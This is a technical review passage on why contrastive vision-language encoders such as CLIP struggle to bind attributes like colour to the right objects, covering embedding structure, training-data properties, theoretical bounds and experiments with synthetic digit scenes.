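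Prakash and colleagues provide some independent evidence. They embedded 42 coloured shapes as images and as phrases, and measured the distance between every pair in each set. If both encoders arranged the shapes the same way, the image distances would match the text distances, but the correlation between them was only 0.51. It was 0.71 among triangles of different colours and −0.21 among circles, although the circles came in only seven colours, which gives 21 pairs, too few to distinguish that value from zero. Fitting a linear map from text to image embeddings brought the two sets of embeddings much closer together but hardly changed the mismatch in how each set was arranged. These distances depend on both the concept vectors and the remainders, so they show that the encoders differ, but not that they differ in how they pair colours with shapes.

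The same change can also move the embeddings of different things in different directions. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) estimated a "clean to dirty" direction from pairs of similar photographs of kitchens and compared it with the change in other pairs. In a CLIP model, this direction had an average cosine of 0.44 with the change in other kitchens, but only 0.25 with the change in rooms and 0.15 with the change in carpets. Some of this mismatch must be noise, because the two photographs in a pair never differ only in cleanliness. CLIP was also more consistent than image classifiers trained on labels, for which most such directions did not carry over at all. Its embeddings are therefore partly regular, as the good fit from concept vectors also suggests.

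A theoretical result may explain why the regular part is the part about concepts. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) requires that a linear classifier trained on some combinations of concepts recognise the same concepts in all other combinations. It proves that, under certain conditions on the training, embeddings that meet this requirement must be sums of concept vectors, with the vectors for different kinds of concept at right angles to each other. CLIP and SigLIP partly fit this description. But the requirement covers only which concepts are present, so an encoder could meet it fully and still be unable to distinguish a scene from the same scene with the objects' colours swapped.

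### Size, position and order of mention

The sum so far has weighted the two objects equally, but in practice CLIP gives them quite different weights. Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, measured this with rendered scenes of everyday objects, where one object in each scene was much larger than the rest. They compared each scene's embedding with the embeddings of single-object pictures and noted which object came closest. They also compared the embeddings of captions such as "pizza and apple and desk" with those of single object names.

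In scenes with two objects, ViT-B/32's image embedding was closer to the larger object than to the smaller one 87% of the time. Its text embedding was closer to the first object named than to the second 62% of the time. Even a slight difference in weight can determine which object is closer, so these figures don't show how unequal the weights are. But the probes reported in *CLIP Under the Microscope* suggest that the smaller object is hard to recover. A linear classifier named the larger object correctly in 99.8% of two-object scenes and the smaller one in only 35.8%. For captions, the figures were 96.9% for the first object and 85.4% for the second.

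An object's position in the picture also affects how well CLIP's embedding represents it. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, showed CLIP photographs of an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture, and had it choose between captions naming one of the two, both or something else. The ViT-B/32 model chose the caption naming both for 62.9% of the pictures in which the smaller object was near the centre, but for only 31.9% of the others. All 17 models they tested had such a gap. An object under a chair is also partly hidden, but the gap persisted when they placed objects of a fixed size on plain textures. They found that the vectors for individual image patches still reflected the off-centre object, while the final embedding drew mostly on the centre.

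Unequal weights can produce a binding margin without any real binding. Take a purely additive model with the four concept vectors at right angles and of length one. The picture shows a large red cube, with weight $w_1$, and a small blue sphere, with weight $w_2$. In the captions, the first object named has weight $v_1$ and the second $v_2$. For "a red cube and a blue sphere" against "a blue cube and a red sphere", the margin before rescaling is

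$$M = (w_1 - w_2)(v_1 - v_2).$$

The correct caption gives more weight to red than to blue, as the image does, while the swapped caption gives more weight to blue. If the image weights are 0.7 and 0.3 and the text weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the correct caption scores 0.08 higher than the swapped one. But if both captions name the small sphere first, the correct caption scores 0.08 lower, and the model chooses the wrong one. The effects of size and order then cancel out over a balanced set of tests, as they should in rendered scenes where neither object is consistently larger. They might not cancel out for photographs, because Abbasi and colleagues found that captions in COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's images, tend to name the largest object early. This could explain some of CLIP's above-chance accuracy on SugarCrepe's attribute swaps, although no one seems to have tested it.

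The same weights affect tests that a model should pass even if it treats a caption as a bag of concepts. Abbasi and colleagues gave CLIP correct captions and wrong ones that named an object missing from the picture. OpenAI's model was right 99.6% of the time when the largest object came first in the correct caption and the missing object came first in the wrong one, but only 52.2% of the time when both came last. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models up to SigLIP 2. Putting copies of the sentence "This is a photo." before a caption made it harder for them to match the caption to its image.

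Abbasi and colleagues attribute the image encoder's bias towards larger objects to its architecture, in which a larger object covers more patches and so contributes more to the final embedding. They argue that the text encoder then learns its bias towards early words from the image encoder during training. In a sample of 200,000 image-caption pairs from LAION, the largest object usually came early in the caption, so giving more weight to early words would bring a caption's embedding closer to its image's.

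Three further results fit this account. Two text encoders trained without images, Sentence-BERT and SimCSE, favoured the last of four objects rather than the first. A CLIP model's bias towards the first object grew steadily between 2 and 10 billion training examples. The bias was also stronger when the first object was physically large. A competing explanation is that the text encoder in most CLIP models lets each word draw only on the words before it, which could favour early words. A CLIP variant without this restriction still favoured the first of four objects, choosing it 44% of the time, but most of the other models chose it more often, so the restriction may contribute. Training a model on captions with the objects in random order would show how much of the bias comes from the data.

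## Why contrastive training does not teach binding

CLIP's bias towards the first object in a caption probably comes from its training, and its failure to bind colours to objects may too. Training only requires the model to pick out each image's caption from the others in the batch. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that the model can do this by treating a caption as an unordered set of concepts, unless the batch contains another caption with much the same words in a different arrangement.

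### A batch that needs no binding

If a model treats images and captions as perfect bags of concepts, and each scene has two colours and two shapes, the cosine between an image and a caption is the share of the four concepts they have in common. The first three captions below belong to the three images, and the last is a swapped caption not yet in the batch.

| Image | "red cube and blue sphere" | "green cube and blue cone" | "red sphere and yellow cone" | Added later: "blue cube and red sphere" |
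|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue sphere | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Green cube, blue cone | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Red sphere, yellow cone | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With the scale factor *t* at its starting value of 14.3, the loss for the three real pairs is 0.001. The model matches all three correctly even though the captions share several words, so learning binding could barely lower the loss further.

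Adding the swapped caption raises the first image's loss from 0.0016 to 0.694, because two captions now have a cosine of 1.00 with that image. The batch loss rises to 0.12. Better recognition of colours and shapes cannot bring the first image's loss below log 2, or 0.693. But if the model learned enough about which colour goes with which shape to lower the swapped caption's cosine to 0.80, that loss would fall to 0.06.

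Real captions seem to be easy to tell apart even without knowing which adjective goes with which noun. Yuksekgonul and colleagues scrambled captions from COCO (5,000 test images) and Flickr30k (1,000) in several ways, then tested how well models matched them with their images. One way shuffled only the nouns and adjectives, which turned a caption about a blue ball and a green chair into "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene". Most models lost little accuracy. They also lost little when the researchers cut the images into strips or squares and shuffled those instead.

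CLIP's training batches are more than six times as large as the COCO test, so close matches should be more common in them. Still, *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* also describes training batches as rarely containing captions that a bag of concepts could not match to the right image. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021) found in *A Fistful of Words* that unordered lists of words could replace most training captions. When they also balanced how often each word appeared, zero-shot classification improved.

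### An upper limit on the reward for binding

Lo turned this argument into a bound on how much binding can lower the loss. The bound uses a simplified task in which the model compares an image's correct caption with one wrong caption. With probability π, the swap rate, the wrong caption is the swapped caption. Otherwise it is the caption of a random scene, which may by chance contain the same objects and attributes as the correct caption. The probability of this is the collision rate, $\pi_{\text{impl}}$. If the correct caption scores *m* higher than the wrong one, the loss is log(1 + $e^{-m}$).

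Any model has a bag-of-concepts counterpart, which gives each caption the average score of all captions with the same objects and attributes. Lo proved that

$$L_{\text{bag}} - L_{\text{model}} \le (\pi + \pi_{\text{impl}})\log 2 + e^{-(\Delta - 2R)}.$$

Here Δ is the smallest amount by which the original model prefers a correct caption to one with different concepts, and *R* is the largest difference between its scores for captions with the same concepts. The proof considers two cases:

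- If the wrong caption has the same concepts as the correct one, the bag-of-concepts model gives them equal scores and its loss is log 2. The original model's loss can't be below zero, so it saves at most log 2.
- If the concepts differ, averaging moves each score by at most *R*. The correct caption still wins by at least Δ − 2*R*, which keeps the loss below $e^{-(\Delta-2R)}$.

Suppose training includes no deliberate swaps and the collision rate is 1 in 10,000. The first term is then 0.0001 × 0.693, or about 0.00007. For the tail, suppose *t* is 100, correct captions score at least 0.15 higher in cosine than captions with different concepts, and the scores of captions with the same concepts differ by at most 0.01. Then Δ is 15, *R* is 1 and the tail is $e^{-13}$, or about 0.000002. Binding can therefore lower the loss by at most about 0.00007, which is about a ten-thousandth of the loss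 from guessing between two captions.

The tail is sometimes larger. If some wrong captions with different concepts score nearly as high as the correct one, Δ is small and the bound is too loose to be useful. This happened in Lo's simulation, which used six objects and four attributes. After Lo corrected for it, the simulated losses agreed with the theory to within 0.006.

Lo's simplified task also has only one wrong caption per image, whereas CLIP's has 32,767. At a collision rate of 1 in 10,000, each CLIP batch would contain about three colliding captions per image, and binding could then matter a good deal. But the rate on the web is probably far lower. If each of CLIP's 400 million training captions had exactly one swapped counterpart elsewhere in the data, an image's batch would include that counterpart only about once in 12,000 batches. Binding could then reduce the loss for choosing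 the image's caption by at most about 0.00006 on average. Most web captions presumably have no such counterpart.

Lo shows that the loss hardly penalises reversed binding either. A model that scored every caption as if its attributes had been swapped would get every swap test wrong, but its loss would exceed the original model's by only about the swap rate times the average binding margin scaled by *t*. With a swap rate of 1 in 10,000 and a scaled margin of 1, the difference is about 0.0001.

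Lo notes that the model with the lowest possible loss does bind, if nothing limits what it can compute, so these results don't prove that CLIP must fail to bind. But binding lowers the loss so little that limited capacity, or stopping training early, could easily outweigh the advantage. The theory leaves open which of the many solutions with nearly the same loss training will find.

### Training on coloured digits

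It is hard to control how often web captions make binding useful, so Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, built a small artificial setting where they could control this. The paper revises the study that introduced the three-step binding measure, which filters out recognition failures before testing swaps.

Each picture is a 3 by 3 grid on a black background, with handwritten digits in one or two cells. A digit has one of seven colours, three thicknesses, three rotations and two sizes, and it may also have a swelling, a fracture or both. Each of the ten digits can therefore appear with 504 combinations of attributes. A program writes the captions by listing some of the attributes before each digit and, if there are two digits, joining their descriptions with "and".

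The researchers varied four properties of the training data. To find realistic values for these properties, they annotated 100 image-caption pairs from Conceptual 12M, a web dataset of about 12 million pairs. They chose the ideal values based on their experiments.

| Property | Realistic | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Images with two digits | 95% | 100% |
| Two-digit images whose captions describe both | 60% | 100% |
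| Average number of attributes given per digit | 0.57 | 3.5 |
| Images with a salient digit | 90% | 0% |

A salient object is one that stands out to a viewer. In the digit pictures, the salient digit is in the centre cell and always comes first in the caption.

Gurung and colleagues trained small CLIP models with six layers in each encoder from scratch and averaged the results over three runs. The standard setup used batches of 16 pairs and 32-dimensional embeddings. Every test image showed two digits, and the captions gave three or four attributes for each digit.

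The first version of the study reported a binding accuracy for colour of 49.95% with realistic data and 94.70% with ideal data, where chance is 50%. With ideal data, larger batches and larger embeddings, accuracy reached 99.99%. The revised figures, in per cent, are almost the same:

| Data | Batch size | Embedding size | Colour | Size | Rotation | Thickness | Swelling | Fracture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
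| Realistic | 16 | 32 | 50.5 | 54.5 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 53.3 | 52.3 |
| Realistic | 256 | 256 | 54.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 | 55.4 | 54.6 | 50.1 |
| Ideal | 16 | 32 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 90.0 | 66.4 | 61.9 |
| Ideal | 256 | 256 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

So a model with two separate encoders and an ordinary contrastive loss can learn to bind, at least for scenes this simple.

Gurung and colleagues conclude that larger batches and models do not enable binding on realistic data. This holds for colour, but accuracy for rotation reached 74%, so scale did help with some attributes. It helped more on ideal data, where the accuracies for swelling and fracture rose by more than 30 points. This follows from the batch argument, since a larger batch is more likely to include captions that a model can tell apart only by binding, provided that the data contain them.

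The models might have learned each combination of digit and colour as a separate category. To check, Gurung and colleagues left some combinations, such as red zeros and blue fours, out of training and tested the models on those. The four properties affected binding in the same way as before, although the models recognised the digits less well.

### What each data property does

To see which properties matter most, Gurung and colleagues started with the ideal data and made one property realistic at a time. The last column is the mean over all six attributes.

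| Training data | Colour | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All ideal | 94.7 | 82.8 |
| Realistic share of two-digit images | 83.5 | 81.6 |
| Realistic share of captions describing both digits | 95.9 | 83.9 |
| Realistic number of attributes | 51.4 | 55.2 |
| Realistic salience | 55.7 | 57.4 |
| All realistic | 50.5 | 51.9 |

Gurung and colleagues emphasise captioners' tendency to describe the most salient object, but captions that mention few attributes harmed binding at least as much. Either problem alone brought binding accuracy close to chance, even when everything else was ideal.

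**Several objects in the image.** A picture of a single red 7 gives the model no practice at binding, because no other digit could be red. Binding of every attribute improved steadily as two-digit images became more common. In the table, making 5% of the images single-digit lowered colour accuracy by 11 points, but the mean fell by only one point, so part of the drop for colour may be variation between training runs.

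**Several objects in the caption.** Describing both digits more often also improved binding, but less strongly. For some attributes, a small share of such captions was enough, and describing both digits in only 60% of captions did no harm when the setting was otherwise ideal. This is probably because a caption that describes only one of two digits can also require binding. "Blue 4" fits a picture of a blue 4 and a yellow 7 but not one of a yellow 4 and a blue 7, and a model that represents pictures as bags of concepts cannot distinguish the two because they contain the same concepts.

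The realistic value of 60% may be too high, however. It is the average share of an image's objects that the caption mentions in the annotated web images. If every image had two objects and every caption mentioned at least one, an average of 60% would mean that only 20% of captions mentioned both.

Binding was poor when captions gave few attributes, peaked at about 3.5 per digit, and then declined. When captions give too few attributes, they rarely describe both digits. If all six attributes are equally likely to appear, about one in 200 realistic captions gives the colours of both digits, compared with one in three in ideal data.

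When captions give too many attributes, each becomes so distinctive that a list of its words identifies the image. If captions name two different digits and only their colours, the chance that a random caption matches another with the two colours exchanged is 1 in 2,205. If captions give all six attributes of both digits, the chance that one differs from another only by exchanging the two colours falls to about 1 in 11 million.

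Even a small share of training images with a salient digit reduced binding, and a share above 75% reduced it severely. If the caption always starts with the digit in the centre, the model can match image and caption by giving more weight to that digit and its attributes. It can then reject many wrong captions without identifying which attributes belong to the other digit. This is consistent with CLIP's embeddings, which give more weight to large or central objects and to the first object in the caption.

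### Why colour is hard to bind

These models recognised colour easily, but on data with fewer attributes per digit they bound it poorly unless nearly all the images and captions included two digits. Gurung and colleagues suggest that the models bind colour late because it is informative. Knowing that a picture contains a 6 and something green already rules out most other captions in the batch, so knowing that the 6 is green adds little.

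A rough count supports this. If captions named two different digits and gave each one of two sizes, a random other caption would have the same digits with their sizes swapped once in 180 cases. With seven colours instead of two sizes, this would happen once in 2,205 cases. Size swaps would therefore appear in training about twelve times as often as colour swaps, so training would reward binding size more often.

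The pattern changes when captions give more attributes, because both colours then appear often enough for their pairing to matter. At an average of 1.8 attributes per digit, with the other properties ideal, binding accuracy was 70% for colour and 92% for size. At 3.5 attributes, it was 95% for colour and 91% for size. According to the first version of the study, the model may rely so heavily on colour that it binds colour instead of learning to recognise other attributes well.

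How many values an attribute can have doesn't fully explain how well models bind it. Swellings and fractures are each either present or absent, yet models with small batches and small embeddings bound them much less well than colour on ideal data.

### Adding swapped captions on purpose

If swaps are too rare, an obvious remedy is to add them. NegCLIP, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced for natural images, generates a wrong caption for each image-caption pair by exchanging words or phrases in the correct one. The model then compares each of the *N* images in a batch with 2*N* captions. The caption-to-image loss leaves out the generated captions because they have no matching image. NegCLIP can also add images that closely resemble those already in the batch.

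Gurung and colleagues tried this on digits with realistic data. Generated captions raised binding accuracy for colour from 50.47% to 77.10%, and accuracy was 72.84% when similar images were added as well. Size and rotation improved about as much as colour with generated captions alone, but fracture reached only 55%. The gain for colour is strong evidence for the batch argument, because the images and their correct captions stayed the same.

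One reason NegCLIP did not match the 94.66% from ideal data may be that it can only rearrange what a caption already contains. A caption such as "7 and 4" has no attributes to swap, and most digits in the realistic captions have none. The experiment compares hard negatives on poor data with ordinary training on good data. The result suggests that hard negatives cannot fully compensate for sparse captions, but it does not show how well they would work with good data.

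### From digits to web images

Gurung and colleagues expect the same relationships to hold for web data, but they acknowledge that they tested only artificial images. The annotated sample has only 100 pairs, but if 90 of the 100 images have a salient object, the true share is probably between about 83% and 94%, which is still in the range where binding failed on digits.

The definitions are a bigger concern, because the annotators had to decide what counted as an object and what stood out. The image-text pairs also came from a different collection from the one OpenAI used for CLIP. Being in the centre of a grid is a crude stand-in for all the ways an object can attract attention. The digit pictures never have more than two objects, while web images often contain many.

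The digit captions also use fewer than 35 different words, so swaps occur by chance even in small batches. In a batch of 256 captions that each gave only two digits and their colours, about 11% of the images would have their exact colour swap among the other captions. Web captions are so much more varied that swaps might still be extremely rare after removing salience and adding attributes. Long, detailed captions could even make binding less necessary, as they did for digits with more than 3.5 attributes.

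Experiments on natural images give some support to both sides. In *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance*, Stone, Soltau and colleagues (2024) greatly improved a standard CLIP model's scores on ARO and SugarCrepe by training it on better captions. This fits the finding that sparse captions hinder binding, although a model can also score well on ARO by rejecting implausible captions. By contrast, *SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP models performed worse overall when richer, machine-written captions entirely replaced the originals. The two results are compatible, because a model could get worse overall and still bind better.

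*No Hard Negatives Required* tests more directly whether long captions are the problem. It points out that a model can usually match a long caption to its image just from the concepts mentioned, but that this isn't enough for a short phrase such as "a red couch", because many other images contain a couch and something red. Fine-tuning SigLIP on richer captions raised its accuracy on SugarCrepe's attribute swaps from 71.5% to 74.2%. When the researchers also trained it to match images with short phrases from those captions, accuracy rose to 78.5%, without any artificially swapped captions in training. Adding the short phrases raised accuracy on replaced attributes by only 2.3 points, compared with 4.3 for swaps, so better recognition is unlikely to explain the whole gain on swaps.

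Rare swaps are probably not the only obstacle to learning binding from natural images. Lo reports that, on COCO photographs, raising the swap rate during training from 0 to 1 increased accuracy on swapped captions only from 62% to 70%, even though training then rewarded binding as often as possible.

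## Whether a single vector per image can bind attributes at all

Better training data can help only if some arrangement of vectors can bind attributes to objects. Kang and colleagues argue that none can. They conclude that even if perfect encoders could put each image and caption anywhere on the unit sphere, cosine similarity could not capture both what is in a picture and which attribute belongs to which object. Lo and Uselis and colleagues disagree. Kang and colleagues' argument depends on an assumption that is roughly true of CLIP but need not hold for other encoders.

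### The impossibility argument

Kang and colleagues begin with conditions that an ideal set of embeddings should meet. For colours and shapes, they are:

1. A picture of a cube scores higher with "cube" than with any other object's name. A picture of a cube and a sphere scores higher with either name than with the name of an absent object.
2. Two pictures of a cube in different colours are more similar to each other than to a picture of a different object.
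3. A red cube and a blue cube have different embeddings, and the red cube's is closer to the embedding of "red".
4. A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere has a different embedding from a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere.

The proof tries to show that embeddings that meet the first three conditions must break the fourth. It starts with a picture of two objects whose individual embeddings are $x_1$ and $x_2$, out of *m* objects in all. Kang and colleagues look for the unit vector *x* that is as similar as possible to these two and as dissimilar as possible to the rest. This means maximising

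$$x\cdot\Big(x_1+x_2-\sum_{j=3}^{m}x_j\Big) = x\cdot\Big(2(x_1+x_2)-\sum_{j=1}^{m}x_j\Big).$$

They take the last sum to be about zero, reasoning that random directions in a high-dimensional space are spread symmetrically. The best *x* is then $x_1+x_2$, rescaled to length one. Their first lemma is therefore that the embedding of a two-object picture is the normalised sum of its objects' embeddings.

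The second lemma adds colour. By the second condition, painting a cube red should move its embedding only slightly, and by the third, it should move it towards "red". Kang and colleagues assume that it moves exactly in the direction of the caption embedding $y_{\text{red}}$:

$$x_{\text{red cube}} = c\,x_{\text{cube}} + p\,y_{\text{red}}, \qquad x_{\text{red sphere}} = c\,x_{\text{sphere}} + p\,y_{\text{red}}$$

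Here *c* is slightly below 1. The amount of red, *p*, is the same for both shapes as long as neither is more closely associated with red than the other. Blue works the same way with an amount *q*. Before rescaling, the picture of a red cube and a blue sphere is therefore

$$c\,(x_{\text{cube}}+x_{\text{sphere}}) + p\,y_{\text{red}} + q\,y_{\text{blue}},$$

and so is the picture of a blue cube and a red sphere. The two embeddings coincide, which breaks the fourth condition.

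If this followed from the conditions alone, no encoder could avoid it. Kang and colleagues therefore conclude that retraining CLIP, fine-tuning it or projecting its embeddings into another space cannot fix the problem. A better scoring rule applied to the same embeddings could not fix it either, since its inputs would be identical for both scenes. This is why they propose comparing image patches with words.

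### Where the argument breaks

The first lemma wrongly treats a sum of random unit vectors as zero. In a high-dimensional space, such vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so the sum of *m* of them has a length of about √*m*. With 512 objects this length is about 23, while $2(x_1+x_2)$ has a length of about 2.8. The sum is zero if the vectors are evenly spread, like the corners of a regular simplex (a triangle or tetrahedron in more dimensions). Correcting this error alone doesn't make binding possible, because the corrected optimum also depends only on which objects are present.

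The larger problem is that the proof finds the embedding that maximises the scores of present objects, whereas the conditions only require those objects to score higher than absent ones. Suppose the objects' names have embeddings at right angles to one another, and *f* is a unit vector at right angles to all of them. A scene with two objects could have the embedding 0.8 times the normalised sum of their name embeddings plus 0.6*f*, and the same scene with the attributes swapped could have the same sum minus 0.6*f*. In both, each present object scores 0.57 and each absent object scores 0, yet the cosine between the two scene embeddings is only 0.28.

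The assumption about colour fails for a similar reason. The third condition requires the red cube to move towards "red", but it may move in other directions too. Give every object, every colour and every combination of the two its own direction, all at right angles, and let

$$x_{\text{red cube}} = 0.8\,(\text{cube}) + 0.57\,(\text{red}) + 0.2\,(\text{red cube}).$$

Now keep the first lemma, so that a picture of two objects is the normalised sum of their vectors. The conditions hold:

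| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Cube and sphere with "cube" | 0.57 |
| Cube and sphere with an absent object's name | 0 |
| Red cube with blue cube | 0.64 |
| Red cube with red sphere | 0.32 |
| Red cube with "red" | 0.57 |
| Blue cube with "red" | 0 |
| Red cube and blue sphere with its swap | 0.96 |

The last row is below 1, so all four conditions hold at once. If each caption has the same embedding as its picture, the binding margin is 0.04. A 512-dimensional embedding has room for 20 objects in 20 colours, which need 20 + 20 + 400 = 440 directions.

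Kang and colleagues tested departures from their assumption by adding random noise to the colour shifts. The embeddings of a scene and its swap still had a cosine of about 1, so they concluded that the two remained indistinguishable. But their condition for distinguishing them requires only a cosine below 1. Linear probes can separate a scene from its swap in CLIP's embeddings, even though CLIP's embeddings of correct and swapped captions are nearly parallel.

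They also tested their conclusion about retraining. After they fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on their synthetic images, it scored 25.5% on WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations where chance is 25%. A small network trained to score image-text pairs from CLIP's embeddings got 25.4%. Both attempts failed, but they used little data and tested where objects are, not which colour belongs to which object.

Sums of concept vectors account for most of the variation in CLIP's embeddings, so CLIP mostly behaves as the proof's second lemma assumes. But the coincidence results from that additive code, not from having one vector per image.

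### What the sphere has room for

Lo proves that conditions like these can be satisfied in general. In Lo's version, for every image, its own caption must score higher than the caption of any other scene, including the swap, by at least some fixed margin. The name of each object present must also score higher than the name of each absent object. If embeddings have *N* entries and there are at least *N* + 2 possible objects, both requirements can hold for all scenes of up to *N*/2 objects, rounded down. For CLIP's 512 entries, that is 256 objects.

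The proof first places the objects' names along a curve on the sphere, chosen so that for any set of up to *N*/2 names, some direction is closer to all of those names than to any other. This stays true if the direction changes slightly, so each set of objects has a cone of suitable directions. Each scene then gets its own point in the cone for its objects, and that point is the embedding of both its image and its caption. The correct caption therefore scores exactly 1 and every other caption scores less, including the caption of the swapped scene, which has a different point in the same cone.

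The requirement about names fails when a scene has more than *N*/2 objects. In two dimensions, for example, the limit is one object. If four names, A, B, C and D, lie around a circle in that order, no direction can rank A and C above B and D, because the line from A to C crosses the line from B to D. Real captions seldom name more than a few objects, so this limit cannot explain CLIP's failures.

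The result shows only that suitable vectors exist. The margin it guarantees may be tiny, and Lo does not establish how many dimensions a useful margin would require in general. The construction also assigns each scene its own point, like a lookup table, so it gives a model no way to embed a combination it has not seen. Still, the result means that any impossibility proof must add an assumption about the encoders, and its conclusion applies only to encoders that satisfy that assumption.

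### Multiplying concepts instead of adding them

An encoder can follow a simple rule and still avoid the coincidence if it multiplies the vectors for an object's colour and shape, entry by entry, before it adds the objects together. Four entries are enough to show how:

| Concept | Vector |
|---|---|
| Red | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Blue | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Square | (1, −1, −1, 1) |
| Circle | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

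Adding all four vectors gives (4, 0, 0, 0), whichever colour belongs to which shape. With products, the pairing matters:

$$\text{red}\times\text{square} + \text{blue}\times\text{circle} = (1,-1,1,-1)+(1,-1,1,-1) = (2,-2,2,-2)$$
$$\text{blue}\times\text{square} + \text{red}\times\text{circle} = (1,1,-1,-1)+(1,1,-1,-1) = (2,2,-2,-2)$$

The dot product of the two results is 4 − 4 − 4 + 4 = 0, so the scene and its swap are at right angles. If both encoders use this code, the correct caption has a cosine of 1 with the picture and the swapped caption has a cosine of 0. Four entries are too few to distinguish all four combinations of colour and shape, because a red square and a blue circle get the same vector. With eight entries, all four can have vectors at right angles to each other.

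A product code also extends to new combinations. Because every entry is 1 or −1, multiplying any vector by itself, entry by entry, gives all ones. Multiplying the vectors for a red square, a red circle and a blue square therefore cancels "red" and "square" and leaves the vector for a blue circle. Researchers have not found such a rule for CLIP's embeddings.

Lo analysed a larger version in which every object and attribute has a random vector of ones and minus ones. In a scene of *k* objects, the binding margin is close to 2/*k*. Simulations with 30 objects, 30 attributes and vectors of 4,096 entries gave average margins of 0.9995 for two objects, 0.4999 for four and 0.2493 for eight. The number of entries needed grows with the square of the number of objects in a scene, but only with the logarithm of the number of concepts.

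These margins depend on the image and text encoders using the same concept vectors. If each encoder has its own random vectors, the correct caption scores no better than a wrong one, even though each encoder binds attributes correctly on its own. CLIP seems to have a milder form of this problem, since probing shows that its image and text embeddings encode the pairing of colours and objects along very different directions.

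A picture encoded only by products wouldn't match the names of the objects in it, because the vector for a red square is generally unlike the vector for "square". In Lo's simulations of such encodings, all the objects in a picture ranked above all absent ones at most 1% of the time. Adding each object's own vector to its product fixed this completely for the scene sizes that the theory covers, but halved the binding margin, to 0.1243 for eight objects. Kang and colleagues claim that recognition and binding conflict. An encoder that sums objects in this way does have to divide a fixed length between the two, but it can do both.

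### Encoders that learned to bind

Hand-built vectors do not show whether training can find such a code. The models that Gurung and colleagues trained on pictures of coloured digits show that two separate encoders can learn to bind attributes to objects. Uselis and colleagues tested how well binding extends to objects a model has never seen.

They trained pairs of transformer encoders from scratch, each with about 20 million parameters and an output of 512 numbers. One encoder received a scene of one or two objects as a sequence of symbols. The other received a query naming a single concept, such as "red", or a single object, such as "red square". A contrastive loss pushed each scene towards the queries that matched it. The wrong queries included objects made by swapping attributes within a scene.

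In each experiment, Uselis and colleagues set aside some of the possible objects for testing and trained only on scenes made of the rest, which ranged from 10% to 90% of the total. Each test scene contained only set-aside objects, and the model had to score those objects above the ones created by swapping their attributes.

Models trained on few objects recognised individual concepts but did about as well on objects as a bag of concepts would. Training on more objects raised their accuracy to nearly 100%. This took about 200 of 400 possible objects (50%) and about 750 of 2,500 (30%). With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training rose from 30% to 40%. The two larger sets thus required more training objects than the smallest, but a smaller share of the total.

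After fine-tuning on 14 of the 24 kinds of coloured shape, CLIP failed on unseen combinations. This may be partly because 14 combinations are too few to reveal a general rule, though the same share (58%) might be enough with a larger set of objects.

Uselis and colleagues then examined how the successful models combined concepts. They tried to predict each scene's embedding from three formulas. For a red square followed by a blue circle, with products taken entry by entry, these are:

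| Formula | Predicted embedding |
|---|---|
| Additive | $u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{square}}+u_{\text{blue}}+u_{\text{circle}}$ |
| Product per object | additive part $+\; v^1_{\text{red}}v^1_{\text{square}} + v^2_{\text{blue}}v^2_{\text{circle}}$ |
| Global product | additive part $+\; v^1_{\text{red}}v^1_{\text{square}}v^2_{\text{blue}}v^2_{\text{circle}}$ |

The vectors *u* and *v* are fitted to the embeddings, and the superscripts show that each concept has a separate *v* for each position in the scene. Probes could identify the concepts from all three predictions, but the additive formula failed on objects. Both product formulas did much better, and the global product did best. The global product can distinguish a scene from its swap only because *v* depends on position, since otherwise both scenes would have the same four factors.

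Among about 500 models trained with different settings, those that recognised unseen objects well also tended to have embeddings that the global product predicted well. This does not prove that the models multiply concepts internally, because any regular code might both generalise well and be easy for a flexible formula to fit. In CLIP, by contrast, the same formula predicted the concepts in the embeddings, but accuracy on objects stayed near zero.

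The structure also appears when the scene encoder receives images instead of symbols. Uselis and colleagues repeated the experiments with pictures of coloured squares with coloured borders, including versions with noise and overlapping objects. Probes could again identify unseen objects from the embeddings that the global product predicted.

These models had an easier task than CLIP in two respects. Their training included swapped objects, which rewarded binding, whereas web captions rarely do, as Lo's bound on the training reward shows. Each query also named at most one object, so the query encoder never had to keep two objects' attributes apart. The digit models did have to do that, because their pictures and captions were of two digits. The two sets of experiments are good evidence that one vector per input can support binding in simple scenes, but it is unknown how well this would carry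 over to photographs.

### How far apart a caption and its swap can be

Binding can still conflict with other uses of an embedding. A search engine, for example, should place "a red car and a blue dog" near other descriptions of the same scene. If it also places all captions containing those words close together, it can't separate this caption much from "a blue car and a red dog". Lo expresses this limit as an upper bound on the binding margin.

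The ceiling uses an anchor, which is a unit vector that depends on the words but not on how they are paired. One choice is the embedding of "a photo of a car and a dog, red and blue". Suppose the correct caption $y$ and the swapped caption $y'$ both have a cosine of at least 1 − δ with the anchor *a*. Since all three vectors have length one,

$$\lVert y-a\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,y\cdot a \le 2\delta,$$

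so each caption lies within √(2δ) of the anchor. By the triangle inequality, going from one caption to the other through the anchor is at least as long as going directly:

$$\lVert y-y'\rVert \le \lVert y-a\rVert + \lVert a-y'\rVert \le 2\sqrt{2\delta}.$$

The binding margin can't exceed the distance between the two captions, which is at most 2√(2δ). This limit holds for any image encoder and training method. It is nearly exact when δ is small, because two captions on opposite sides of the anchor can almost reach it.

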